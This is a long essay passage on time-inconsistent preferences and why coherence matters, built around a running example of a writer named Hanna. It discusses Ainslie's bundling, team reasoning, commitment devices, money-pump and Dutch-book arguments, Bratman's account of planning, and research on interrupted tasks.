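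Bundling the choices has no such effect under exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. Suppose this discounting again makes the pages worth 40 tonight, against 50 for the dinner. Delaying both rewards by a week multiplies their values by the same number, so the dinner stays ahead by five to four on every Friday. The four dinners together are worth 51.1 and the four evenings of writing 40.9, and adding more Fridays would not change the order. But an exponential discounter doesn't need the bundle to keep her plans, because if she prefers dinner on Friday evening, she already preferred it the week before.

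### Why tonight's choice counts as a precedent

Hanna has a third option besides four dinners or four evenings of writing. She could go to dinner tonight and write on the other three Fridays. That plan is worth 74.1 to her, more than either bundle. If she believes she would carry it out, she will go to dinner, and next Friday she can make the same plan again.

The bundle affects Hanna's decision only if she doubts that she could make an exception just once. According to Ainslie's *“Eyes open” self-control*, people use their present choices to predict their later ones, which he calls recursive self-prediction. If Hanna goes out tonight, she will expect to go out on later Fridays too, and if she stays in, she can expect to keep staying in. Her choice is then between 61.9 for going out and 64.1 for staying in, so she stays in and writes.

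With only four Fridays, this works only if the precedent is strong. Dinner is ahead by 10 tonight, and writing is ahead by 12.2 on the three later Fridays combined, so going out tonight must reduce her chance of writing on each later Friday by at least 82 percentage points. Over a year of Fridays, writing's later advantage grows to about 37.5, so a reduction of 27 points is enough. As Ainslie points out, hyperbolic discounting leaves distant rewards with relatively high values, so a long series puts more at stake in today's choice.

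Hanna's choice tonight can influence her later choices as well as reveal what she is like. Next Friday she will again find the dinner more tempting, and will stay in only if she expects to do so on the Fridays after that. She will base that expectation largely on what she did tonight. If her later choices were already settled, staying in tonight would be good evidence about them but would not improve them.

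A person's confidence that they will resist temptation can be self-fulfilling, and so can their lack of it. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes Ainslie's example of a sober alcoholic who is tempted by one last binge before giving up drink for good. That would suit him better than giving up now, but after the binge he would have less reason to believe he will stop tomorrow, so the only stable patterns are never drinking and always giving in.

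### How far this is a trade

Ainslie compares a person's bargaining with their future selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can punish a defection by defecting in the next round, and this threat can keep both cooperating.

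If Hanna finds on Saturday that Friday's pages are missing, she cannot punish her past self, because nothing she does can make Friday evening worse. A comment on *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a forum post about Ainslie's theory, therefore calls the situation a sequence of separate dilemmas, since each self plays only once. Hanna's own concern for later Fridays, which is the 12.2 in the example, deters her from lapsing on Friday. If she didn't care about them, she would lose nothing by lapsing. A threat between two people can work even if neither cares about the other, but a bargain between Hanna's selves requires that they already share some interests.

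A future self also cannot consent. Monday's Hanna can put her savings where Friday's Hanna can't reach them, and Friday's Hanna can't refuse or ask for better terms. This raises the moral question of whether separate selves owe each other anything. It is also risky in practice, because the earlier self may be wrong about what the later one will need. Ainslie also describes the relation between selves as limited warfare, which fits this lack of consent better than trade does. The selves have enough in common to gain from cooperating, but each can still act against the others.

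The terms are also easy to evade, because the person who breaks them decides whether they have been broken. On Friday Hanna may remember that it's a friend's birthday. If she can believe afterwards that the birthday was a real exception, going out won't reduce her confidence about next week, and she'll have had the plan worth 74.1. But most Fridays offer some excuse, so someone who wants her rules to survive needs exceptions that are rare and easy to recognise in advance. This is partly why a rule with a clear line, such as no alcohol at all, can be easier to keep than a resolution to drink less. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* explains that we can't fool ourselves into thinking we haven't crossed such a line.

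Clear lines have drawbacks too. Hanna may refuse a farewell dinner for a friend who is moving abroad because she fears that going would weaken her rule, even though going would have been better for her by any standard. And if a person treats a single lapse as strong evidence of how they will act in the future, it can destroy much of their confidence at once. Addiction researchers call this the abstinence violation effect, in which people who have resisted for weeks give in once, conclude that they can't resist, and stop trying.

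### The person as a team

Gold proposes that a person's present and future selves can cooperate without bargaining. The proposal adapts team reasoning, an idea game theorists developed for groups of people. A team member asks "What should we do?", works out the best combination of actions for the team, and does her part. In Gold's version, the team is the person over time. On Friday, Hanna asks what she should do as someone who will also live through all the later Fridays. Willpower, in this account, is her ability to see herself that way.

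In the main example, Jo can study or rest on each of two days and takes an exam on the third. Each day of studying subtracts 3 from her payoff, and passing adds 10. She passes only if she studies on both days. Her total payoff is 4 if she studies twice, 0 if she rests twice and −3 if she studies only once.

Suppose Jo thinks as the whole person on the first day but isn't sure she will on the second. If she doesn't, she will consider only the cost of studying, so she will rest. Let p be the probability that she thinks as the whole person on the second day. Studying on the first day then gives her 4 with probability p and −3 otherwise, so its expected value is 4p − 3(1 − p). That is more than the 0 she gets from resting if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 percent. So even when Jo thinks as a team with her later self, she has good reason to start only if she is confident enough that her later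 self will finish.

This result depends on the exam being pass or fail. If each day of study were worth 5 whether or not she studied on the other day, a self who thought as the whole person would always study, whatever she expected to happen tomorrow, since 5 is more than 3. Gold suggests that people often see their own problems as having thresholds. A smoker who wants to feel healthier won't notice a difference from refusing one cigarette, but he will if he refuses enough of them. Hanna's unfinished book is similar.

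The threshold may also produce some of the cooperation between selves that Gold attributes to team reasoning. Suppose Jo's selves care about each other but give their own day double weight, as in the cinema example. On the second day, if she has already studied once, she counts passing as 10 and the effort as 6, so she studies. On the first day she can foresee this. She counts that day's effort as 6 and the next day's as 3, and the total is still less than 10, so she studies then too. With these numbers, Jo needs team reasoning to start studying only if she gives her own day more than about 2.3 times the weight of the others.

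Gold doubts a version of the theory in which each self cooperates only for mutual advantage and only if assured that the others will too. Such reciprocity seems out of place within one life. The version based on seeing oneself as the whole person avoids this problem, but it gives Friday's Hanna no argument for seeing herself that way. Gold accepts that if she acts only for Friday's interests and goes to dinner, she makes no mistake in choosing means to her ends; thinking as a team changes which ends she has.

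Gold mentions that feeling connected to her later selves might lead a person to identify with her whole life. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips found in 2010 that people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient. That could have been because patient people find it easier to picture the future, but in 2011 Bartels and Oleg Urminsky changed the feeling of connection experimentally. In one experiment, students about to graduate read either that graduation changes a person deeply or that it changes little. Those who expected to remain much the same were more willing to wait for a larger reward.

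A greater willingness to wait could make a large difference in cases like the cinema example. If the filmgoer gave the current evening one and a half times the weight of the others, instead of twice, she would write the report in week 1. The first film would count as 4.5 against 5 for the next one, so she would not need to bargain. Feeling connected would then help her by bringing her selves into agreement rather than by helping them trade. It also works only if the feeling lasts, and finishing a book would require it to last much longer than making one choice after reading a short text.

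### Experiments with bundled choices

Psychologists have tested whether people become more patient when they see their choices as a series. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran such an experiment in 2001, and Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues used a similar design ten years later in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*. According to a systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, both experiments gave participants a series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. One group made each choice separately. The experimenters suggested to a second group that their first choice would probably predict their later ones, but left them free to choose differently each time. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series.

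The forced choice tests whether the sums in the table describe people correctly. Only the suggestion tests Ainslie's idea of a precedent, because only people who can still change their minds have to predict what they will do. According to the review, participants in both experiments discounted the future less after the suggestion, and even less when one choice decided the whole series. Of the four bundling experiments it covers, three showed an effect.

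Hofmeyr and colleagues recruited 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers among students at the University of Cape Town, who made four choices two weeks apart and received the amounts they chose. Smokers chose the larger, later reward more often when it was suggested to them that their first choice predicted the rest, or when they were forced to treat the choices as a series. The effect grew over the series. Non-smokers did not change. The experimenters had expected non-smokers to benefit less because they thought non-smokers already tend to see their choices as a series. This may be right, but the result would look the same if the suggestion had no effect on most people. The 30 smokers were also split into three groups, so each group had only about ten. Participants who heard the suggestion may also have guessed which choice the experimenter hoped for.

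Later experiments have been larger but tested only the forced version. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 people to choose between payments that came singly or in series of three or nine. Longer series made people more patient, by roughly the amount one would predict by adding up the hyperbolically discounted values of the payments. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports the same research group's later test of 302 smokers. Each participant chose between hypothetical gains or between hypothetical losses totalling up to $900. The group spaced the payments according to how steeply each person discounted, so that patient and impatient people faced equally tempting choices.

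Series of three or nine payments again increased the weight that smokers gave to the later amounts, more so for losses than for gains. The effect was small, with series length accounting for about 3.5 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Nine payments had no clearly greater effect than three, though the research group suggests that its method may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

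Rats also become more patient when one choice brings a series of rewards. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so this is good evidence that bundling follows from the way animals discount delayed rewards. It gives little support to the claim that people keep their resolutions by treating each choice as a test. That claim rests mostly on everyday experience and the two small experiments in which people were given a suggestion. Some psychologists have proposed the opposite, that someone who thinks of tonight as the first of many Fridays may find it easier to go out, because she expects to do better on the others.

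### Locking the account

A person who doesn't trust her later selves can use a commitment device to take the decision away from them. The filmgoer could bet a colleague a large sum that she will finish her report in the first week, or she could tear up her cinema ticket. Gold observes that the two methods differ little, since the filmgoer could usually buy another ticket. Most devices that seem to remove an option only make it harder to change one's mind.

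In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested such a device with a bank in the Philippines. Customers could open a savings account and give up access to the money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The economists surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. Women whose earlier answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account.

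The result suggests that some people foresee that they will want to spend their savings, and will accept a restriction to prevent it. But a locked account also gives people a reason to refuse relatives who ask for money, so the result isn't proof. If foresight does explain it, these savers protected their money without needing their present and future selves to agree, or needing to trust their later choices. Coherent preferences over time are worth less where such accounts are available, because the accounts can provide some of the same protection.

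But this works much better for money than for other things. A bank can refuse to give Hanna her cash, but it can't make her write. If she bet a friend that she would write ten pages by Sunday, she could still win with ten bad ones. For work that depends on care and judgement, she needs a later self who wants to do it well.

### When a change of mind is not inconsistent

All this assumes that when people abandon their plans, their preferences are inconsistent over time. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, argue that most of the usual evidence cannot show this. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half chose a healthy one. When the snacks arrived and the experimenters unexpectedly let people choose again, only about 20 percent chose a healthy one.

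People with consistent preferences could also behave this way, although it looks like Hanna and her dinner. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who doesn't know how she will feel next week. There is an 80 percent chance that she will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of value, and a 20 percent chance that she will have eaten too much, crave something light, and prefer the healthy snack by 5. In advance, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so she orders the healthy snack. A week later, she switches four times out of five because she has learned how hungry she is, and her preferences have been consistent throughout.

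Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this. Suppose the options lie on a scale, such as the amount of work to do today, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If researchers observe a person's full ranking in advance, they can rule out consistent preferences only if she prefers one option to another in advance and then reverses that preference every time. People rarely reverse so uniformly. A tendency to change in one direction, however strong, is compatible with consistent preferences.

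The same problem affects attempts to measure how inconsistent people are. In another example, someone has to divide a task between two dates. She plans to split it equally, but when the first date arrives she leaves, on average, 55 percent of the work for the second. Economists would like to infer how much weight she gives to the future compared with the present, where 1 means she is consistent. Under 14 sets of assumptions about what she learned and how quickly the work becomes tiring, the estimates range from 0.15, which would make her extremely impatient, to 8.17, which would mean she cares far more about the future than the present. Economists can make better estimates when they know that news doesn't affect some part of the choice. For example, an extra dollar in the distant future may be worth as much to her on the day as it was when she planned.

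People can still be inconsistent. Many of Halevy's students were, although news about their own finances could have changed some of their answers. But if people often change their plans in response to news, studies of broken plans overstate how much people would gain from making their present and future selves agree.

The reason a person switches snacks also matters when she is deciding whether to lock in her order. The imagined snack eater would lose an average of 0.8 each week if she had to eat the healthy snack she ordered instead of choosing on the day. Someone who switches only because the chocolate is close might be glad to be locked in, yet both people could have identical records of what they ordered and ate.

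## Whether the case for coherence needs a future at all

Every loss described so far happens over time. The trader makes his offers one after another, and the filmgoer misses the best film because of what she did in earlier weeks. Suppose Hanna is about to make the last choice of her life. She has no later selves to rely on, and none who could undo what she does. If she still has a reason to be coherent, it can't come from trade with her future selves. Some philosophers think she has such a reason, because they regard incoherence as a fault in a person's state of mind at a single moment.

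### Selves who share an account

It isn't obvious that anyone makes a mistake in a money pump that takes place over time. Each time Hanna accepts a trade, she gets something she prefers to what she had. If a trader profited from a series of deals with different people, we wouldn't call any of them irrational. It is unclear why we should judge the deals differently when he makes them all with the same person at different times.

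The economist Hanson (2001), in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, argues that the usual warnings about exploitation apply to groups as much as to individuals. When members of a group want different things, an outsider can earn money as a middleman between them. Once they have made every trade that benefits them, he no longer can, and the group deals with outsiders as if it were one person with transitive preferences. But few people worry about such profits, and many towns work hard to attract businesses that will "exploit" them, because the townspeople gain from the trade. Hanson concludes that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational.

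This comparison fails in a case with two contracts. In the first, a trader offers Hanna $100 in eight days if she pays him $60 in seven. Suppose she discounts as steeply as she did when choosing between the dinner and the pages. She then values the $100 at 11.1 and the $60 at 7.5, so she signs. On the seventh day, he offers her $55 immediately in return for $105 the next day. She values the $55 at 55 and the $105 at 52.5, so she signs again. Over the two days she pays $165 and receives $155.

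If the trader had signed the first contract with a patient stranger and the second with an impatient one, he would have earned the same $10 and both strangers would have been content. But Hanna's selves share a bank account, so the two contracts together leave her $5 poorer on Friday and $5 poorer on Saturday. Both selves consider that worse than signing nothing.

Conflict between selves may therefore be no more irrational than conflict between people, but it can still cost money. A couple with a joint account could lose $10 in the same way, and would have the same reason to agree on a policy. This is the trade argument again, and it gives Hanna a reason only while she has later contracts.

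### One choice from three

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a version of the money pump that involves no trades and takes no time. Levy (2014) sets out and rejects the argument in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. In Hanna's case, she chooses once from the three evenings that she ranks in a circle: writing alone (A), the drink (B) and the dinner (C). Whichever she chooses, she prefers another that she could have had. Gustafsson thinks this was the fault in her preferences all along, and that the trader only exposed it.

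Levy replies that this assumes Hanna must judge a choice among all three evenings by her three preferences, which only rank the evenings two at a time. If someone forces her to choose from all three, she could pick at random, or the wider choice could change how she sees the options.

Levy's example of the second possibility comes from the philosopher John Broome. A man called Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. When all three are available he can happily go to Rome, because choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured, not cowardly. Some decision theorists hold that someone who ever chooses one option over another may never choose the second while the first is available. Maurice breaks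 this rule if he chooses Rome from all three, since he chooses home when Rome is the only alternative. Levy takes this as evidence against the rule.

Levy accepts that Maurice's preferences may not really be circular, because staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different option from staying at home after refusing Rome. But as Gustafsson also pointed out, the rule against circular preferences would forbid nothing if we could always divide options this way. Levy therefore imagines someone who sees no difference between getting C instead of A and getting C instead of B. Her preferences do form a cycle. Yet she might still see getting C instead of both A and B as different, and if she doesn't prefer that to A, she can choose A and be satisfied.

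Such a person is possible, but it's hard to see why she would care about having refused both options if she doesn't care which one she refused. Hanna, however, prefers the dinner to the solitary evening for the company, which the dinner would still offer if she could also choose the drink. So she may really have to accept an evening she ranks below another.

It is less clear what she loses. Each evening has exactly one other that she prefers to it, so she could not have chosen better. She doesn't lose money either. If the trader offered her a fourth option, A with a dollar less, she could take A. In the original pump, she paid only because he controlled which offers she saw and when. The only loss left is any dissatisfaction she feels from knowing that she preferred another evening, which would be a harm of inner conflict.

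### A dollar for the same chances

A person with circular preferences can lose money in a single choice if the options are lotteries. Suppose Hanna must choose one of two tickets, and a wheel with three equally likely colours will then decide how she spends the evening.

| Colour | Ticket X | Ticket Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A, writing alone | B, the drink |
| Green | B, the drink | C, the dinner |
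| Blue | C, the dinner | A, writing alone |

She prefers evening A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever colour comes up, Ticket X gives her an evening she prefers to the one the other ticket would give, so she would pay a dollar more for it. But both tickets give her a one in three chance of each evening, so in a single choice she has paid a dollar for chances she could have had for nothing. Since money may be of little use to someone making her last choice, she could instead give up half an hour of the evening.

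The argument combines two principles. One is that a ticket is better if it gives a better result whatever happens. The other is that two tickets are equally good if they give the same chances of the same results. Each is plausible, but someone with Hanna's preferences can't follow both. If she were also offered a third ticket, giving C on red, A on green and B on blue, she would prefer X to Y, Y to the third ticket, and the third ticket to X, although all three offer the same chances of A, B and C.

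Hanna could reject the second principle. She might care how her evening compares with the one the other ticket would have given her if the wheel had stopped at the same colour. The dollar would then buy her a favourable comparison every time. Wanting this is strange but not contradictory. In practice, the tickets are also no easier to find than a trader who deals in evenings. The lottery shows that circular preferences can be expensive even when no future is involved, but it gives no reason to think they often are.

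### Exploitability as a symptom

Philosophers make a similar argument about beliefs using a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance that it won't. She pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back one dollar. She could buy both bets at the same moment, so the loss doesn't depend on a change of mind.

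The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought such arguments show that someone who would accept the bets has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Hanna's two bets together amount to a dollar, but she values them at $1 if she thinks of them as a dollar and at $1.20 if she thinks of them as two bets. Lewis held that contradictory opinions are irrational whether or not they are risky. He did not think the arguments were really about the danger of losing money, since few people offer such bets and we can refuse to deal with those who do.

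If he is right, exploitability is a symptom of incoherence, but it may be an unreliable one. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's beliefs can break the rules of probability without committing her to the losing bets. Hanna might weigh both possible results before buying the bet on rain. She would gain 40 cents if it rained and lose 60 cents if it didn't, and she gives each result a weight of 0.6. The bet is worth 24 − 36 = −12 cents to her, so she refuses it. By this method she would pay less than 50 cents for either bet, so she couldn't lose money by buying both. Her beliefs are still just as incoherent, but a bookmaker couldn't profit from them in this way.

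Lewis's diagnosis fits the lottery tickets well, because Hanna puts different values on identical chances. It fits her original cycle less well. When she compares A with B directly, her only opinion is that A is better. She gets the opposite opinion by reasoning that she prefers B to C and C to A, so ought to prefer B to A. But that step assumes that preferences should be transitive, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

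On Lewis's view, the small sums that economists found in grocery records are little evidence of how serious incoherence is, because a person can be incoherent without ever losing money. But this also makes his argument less useful to someone asking what coherence would do for her. The argument shows that something is wrong with her opinions, but not whether fixing it would make her better off.

### Decisions instead of sequences

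Hedden also rejects arguments based on losses over time. He begins with what a person ought to do given her beliefs. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think that your pills are painkillers, you ought in this sense to hand them over, even if they are rat poison. But you can only choose among your options, so we need to know what counts as an option. You can't now make it true that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, so it makes no sense to say that you ought to, however wonderful it would be.

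Hedden sets three conditions on what counts as an option. You must be able to do it, you must believe you can do it, and what your options are must depend only on your beliefs and desires. He concludes that your options are the decisions you can make right now. On Monday, Hanna can decide to write on Saturday, but the writing itself is not yet one of her options, and neither is any series of actions spread over the week. Only her individual decisions can be rational or irrational, so the series isn't irrational even if it predictably works out badly for her.

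An advantage of this account is that it can deal with people who doubt their self-control. Suppose a friend invites Hanna to read aloud on Sunday from a chapter she hasn't written yet. It would be best to accept and then write the chapter, and worst to accept and then not write it. Accepting is part of the best plan, which suggests that she ought to accept, but she probably won't write the chapter, which suggests that she ought to decline. According to Hedden, she should compare deciding to accept with deciding to decline, given what she expects to do afterwards.

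If he is right, Hanna's last choice is subject to the same rational requirements as any other. Any coherence rationality requires of her applies to each moment separately, so her earlier and later selves are not irrational merely because they undo each other's work.

The trade argument can still hold, because it concerns what Hanna gains, not whether she is irrational. If she cares on Monday about finishing the book, she has a reason then to make Saturday's writing more likely, for example by preparing an outline. But if on some day she cares only about that day, we can't call her irrational just because her choices fit badly with those of her other selves.

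### Why a losing series still looks foolish

Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then pay another nickel to swap back. Most of us would find this foolish, even if you wanted each swap at the time. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) tries to explain this reaction without assuming that rationality has any rules that apply across time. He uses the term "diachronic misfortune" for a series of actions that leaves someone with a worse outcome, by her own standards, than another series she could have chosen.

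Doody uses two game shows to illustrate that some misfortunes seem foolish and others don't. In one, the contestant knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She must put a $50 voucher in one box, and then choose which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in box B. A moment later she imagines the ski slopes, changes her mind and takes box A, without the voucher.

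In the other show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise but doesn't know which box contains the ranch holiday. The host has rolled a die, and there is a five in six chance that it is in box B. The contestant puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch holiday is in box A, and takes box A without the voucher.

Both contestants could have had the same holiday and $50 more, though both made reasonable decisions at each step. In the show with the skiing holiday, it made sense to put the voucher in box B as long as the contestant thought there was at least a 50% chance she would still prefer the beach. Yet she seems irrational, while the contestant who wanted the ranch holiday seems merely unlucky.

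Doody thinks the difference is that the first contestant could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken box B, she could have told a story in which she knew her own mind and everything went to plan. The second contestant couldn't do this, because everyone knew about the die. People depend on one another, so they want to seem like good teammates, who don't lose bets or have unstable preferences. According to Doody, they have absorbed this so deeply that they can't help wanting flattering but plausible stories about themselves. The contestant who switches to skiing fails to serve something she wants at that moment, so her mistake doesn't depend on any rule that covers both rounds.

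A simpler explanation would be that the ranch contestant learned something new, while the other only changed her mind. Doody accepts that switching to skiing would not seem irrational if the contestant's doctor had just phoned to say that she was allergic to salt water. But if rationality concerns only single moments, we still need to explain why we criticize someone for changing her mind without new information. Doody's account explains this, though its main support is our intuitions about a few invented cases.

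Hanson also suspects that we care about consistency partly because appearing consistent shows mental ability. It would do so if less able minds find it harder to be consistent and other people can easily spot inconsistencies. This motive could explain why we criticise inconsistent people so much more than inconsistent groups. It could also lead us to value consistency more than its other benefits justify.

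If either of them is right, coherence has a social benefit besides trade and inner peace. Hanna's friends can plan with her more easily if they can predict what she will want. On Doody's view, the desire for a good story might matter even in Hanna's last choice. She would have no future to be consistent with, but she could still want her last evening to make sense of the years before it.

### Governing oneself over time

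In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) offers a reason to keep to one's plans that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In his view, a person governs herself at a particular moment when her own practical standpoint guides what she does, and that standpoint must be coherent enough to give her a clear position on the question she faces. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each relevant moment, and her plans must connect those moments. Ulysses managed his future behaviour by having himself tied to the mast, but he did not govern himself while the sirens sang. The savers who locked their accounts were in a similar position, at least with respect to the locked money.

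Bratman's main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and he can't measure one value against the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to leave. Each decision follows from something he deeply values, so he governs himself both times. But by switching, he breaks the connection between his earlier and later plans, and to that extent he governs himself less well over time.

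Not every change of plan has this effect. A law student may switch from criminal law to tort law because she has learned something that gives her a conclusive reason to. Refusing to switch would then be stubborn, and her larger plan of earning a law degree continues either way.

Bratman rejects the idea that the earlier and later selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks the agreement. He thinks a better comparison is with people who do something together, though he adds that there is only one person here. Suppose Hanna outlines a chapter on Monday and writes it on Saturday. On Monday she intends to write it on Saturday because she will still intend to then. On Saturday she sees herself as carrying out what she planned. The outline fits the writing, her Monday intention depends partly on her expecting to have the Saturday one,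 her Saturday intention depends partly on the Monday one, and she knows all this. Two people writing a book together would have similar connections between their intentions, except that each could influence the other.

It isn't clear how much the young man loses by changing his mind once. If he changes it every month, he will do little for either his mother or the Free French, but the trade argument already explains that loss. Bratman's account adds something only if governing one's own life over time is valuable apart from what it achieves. Many people would say it is, although someone who enjoys following each new enthusiasm might disagree.

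His account also requires less coherence than a utility function does. The young man doesn't have to decide whether his mother matters more than his country, or by how much. He can leave that gap in his ranking and keep to the choice he has made, because a plan can take the place of a missing preference, as in the case of Kay and her holidays.

In Hanna's last choice, plans could connect her only to her past. She might finish the chapter because it completes years of work, but she would have no reason to start another. But governing herself at that moment would matter as much as ever. If she were so divided between the book and her friends that she had no clear position on how to spend the evening, she would still lack something Bratman considers part of self-governance.

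### Whether coherence matters in itself

Lewis called contradictory opinions irrational even if they lead to no loss, but one can accept this and still ask why anyone should care. The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be coherent as such. Hanna, for example, intends to finish her book and believes that she can't do so without writing on Saturday, yet she doesn't intend to write on Saturday. She could become coherent by deciding to write, by giving up the book, or by persuading herself that the book will get finished anyway. Persuading herself would be foolish, but it would make her just as coherent as deciding to write.

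If the book is worth finishing, that gives her a reason to write on Saturday. She would have this reason even if her attitudes already fitted together, and it is hard to see what coherence adds to it. The aim of being coherent also doesn't determine which of her circular preferences she should give up, and neither did the lost dollar. To decide that, she has to think about what the evenings would be like.

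One could reply that incoherence is a useful warning because, like a column of figures that doesn't add up, it shows that there is an error somewhere, even if it doesn't show where. This is a good reply if some of Hanna's attitudes can be mistaken, as her belief about Saturday can. It is weaker for her preferences among the three evenings. If nothing makes one evening better than another except that she prefers it, her circular preferences may not contain an error.

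Kolodny's doubt barely weakens the trade argument, in which coherence is worth having for the sake of other things, such as a finished book. It is a greater problem for the arguments that need only a single moment. Gustafsson and Lewis may have identified a real fault, but Hanna could reasonably ask what harm it does her on her last evening. She is unlikely to be offered lottery tickets that exploit it, and much more likely to be distracted from the dinner by thoughts of the book.

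## How competing goals take up attention

Suppose Hanna goes to the dinner on Friday and keeps thinking about her chapter. Psychologists explain this kind of distraction by saying that while someone has an active goal, she thinks of things connected with it more easily, even after she has turned to something else. Hanna closed her file at five, but at nine a friend's remark about his mother reminds her of a character. The dinner is a goal of hers too, and it requires her to listen to her friend. She can try to keep both the chapter and the conversation in mind and follow the conversation less well, switch between them and lose her place each time, or push the chapter out of her mind, which takes effort.

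If this is right, her second goal takes up some of her attention immediately, whatever she does later. But a goal could stay active without distracting her, or distract her without conflicting with her other goals.

### Memory for interrupted tasks

In 1926 the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person carries out the intention. The following year Bluma Zeigarnik published a test of whether people therefore remember unfinished tasks better. She gave 32 adults and children about twenty small tasks, interrupted them on half, and later asked which tasks they remembered. They named more of the interrupted ones. Psychologists call this the Zeigarnik effect, and many still assume it is real.

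Later experiments have not confirmed it. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined 38 publications that compared memory for interrupted and finished tasks. On average, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, whereas Zeigarnik had reported 1.9. Her figure is higher partly because she averaged each person's ratio. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four and eight. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though together they recalled as many finished tasks as interrupted ones. It is better to average the numbers of tasks first and then divide. This gives a ratio of 1.61 for Zeigarnik's participants, still much higher than most later researchers found.

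Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik's participants were more absorbed in the tasks, because professors had great authority in the 1920s and people were less used to interruptions. But their own figures don't fit this explanation well. When experimenters put people under pressure to do well, for example by presenting the tasks as a measure of intelligence, the ratio was 0.88. When they kept the atmosphere relaxed, it was 1.07. Perhaps pressure helps people who expect to succeed to remember their unfinished tasks, while people who fear failure prefer to remember what they finished. In a 1953 experiment by John Atkinson, people with a strong motive to achieve recalled more interrupted tasks under pressure, by 1.24 to 1. But across the seven publications that measured this motive, it made little difference.

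Maria Ovsiankina's finding has held up better. In 1928 she reported that people tend to return to an interrupted task when they can, without being asked. Across 21 publications, they did so about 67 percent of the time. In a 2020 online experiment, researchers interrupted 875 people during a computer game with a message about a network problem and an instruction to wait a minute. About 74 percent dismissed the message and went on playing.

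These percentages are hard to interpret because we don't know how often people would pick up the same task for other reasons. Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67 percent with a chance rate of 50 percent, but someone alone in a room with a half-finished puzzle will probably work on it because there is nothing else to do. Ghibellini and Meier also warn that the figure is only indicative. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in 1933 in which people returned to interrupted tasks even when they could have chosen interesting new ones.

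An interrupted intention can therefore affect what people do without being easier to recall. A theory from the 1990s explains this by supposing that the intention stays slightly active, below awareness, until there is a chance to carry it out. In an experiment from 1969, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, went back to a puzzle they couldn't remember starting. But they had twenty minutes to wait, so they may have gone back to it out of boredom.

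If the activation stays below awareness, it may do Hanna no harm at dinner. It could even help her, because her earlier self relies on her to go back to the chapter on Saturday. But resuming a puzzle after a short break is much easier than resuming a book after a week.

### Other goals that intrude on reading

To test whether an unfinished goal takes up attention, an experimenter has to see whether it disrupts something else. In *Consider it done!*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) reminded people of unfulfilled goals and then gave them unrelated tasks. People had intrusive thoughts about these goals while reading, and in other experiments words connected with the goals came to mind more readily. According to *How to Avoid Being Distracted From Your Goals*, an article on a psychology website, one of the texts was a novel, and thoughts of an unfinished everyday task kept interrupting the readers.

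Masicampo and Baumeister also let some participants make a specific plan for the unfinished goal. These people no longer had the intrusive thoughts, and the goal-related words no longer came to mind so easily. The effect did not require them to make any progress on the goal or to feel differently about it. They conclude that a plan suspends the drive to reach a goal until the time set for acting on it. If they are right, Hanna would enjoy the dinner more after deciding to start on the second scene at nine on Saturday morning. A vague intention to write over the weekend would help her less.

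The people whose intrusive thoughts had stopped were also the ones who later carried out their plans. Masicampo and Baumeister take this as evidence that a plan works only if the person seriously intends to follow it. But the experimenters could control only who made a plan, not who was serious about it, so some participants may have had easier tasks, which they worried about less and were more likely to finish.

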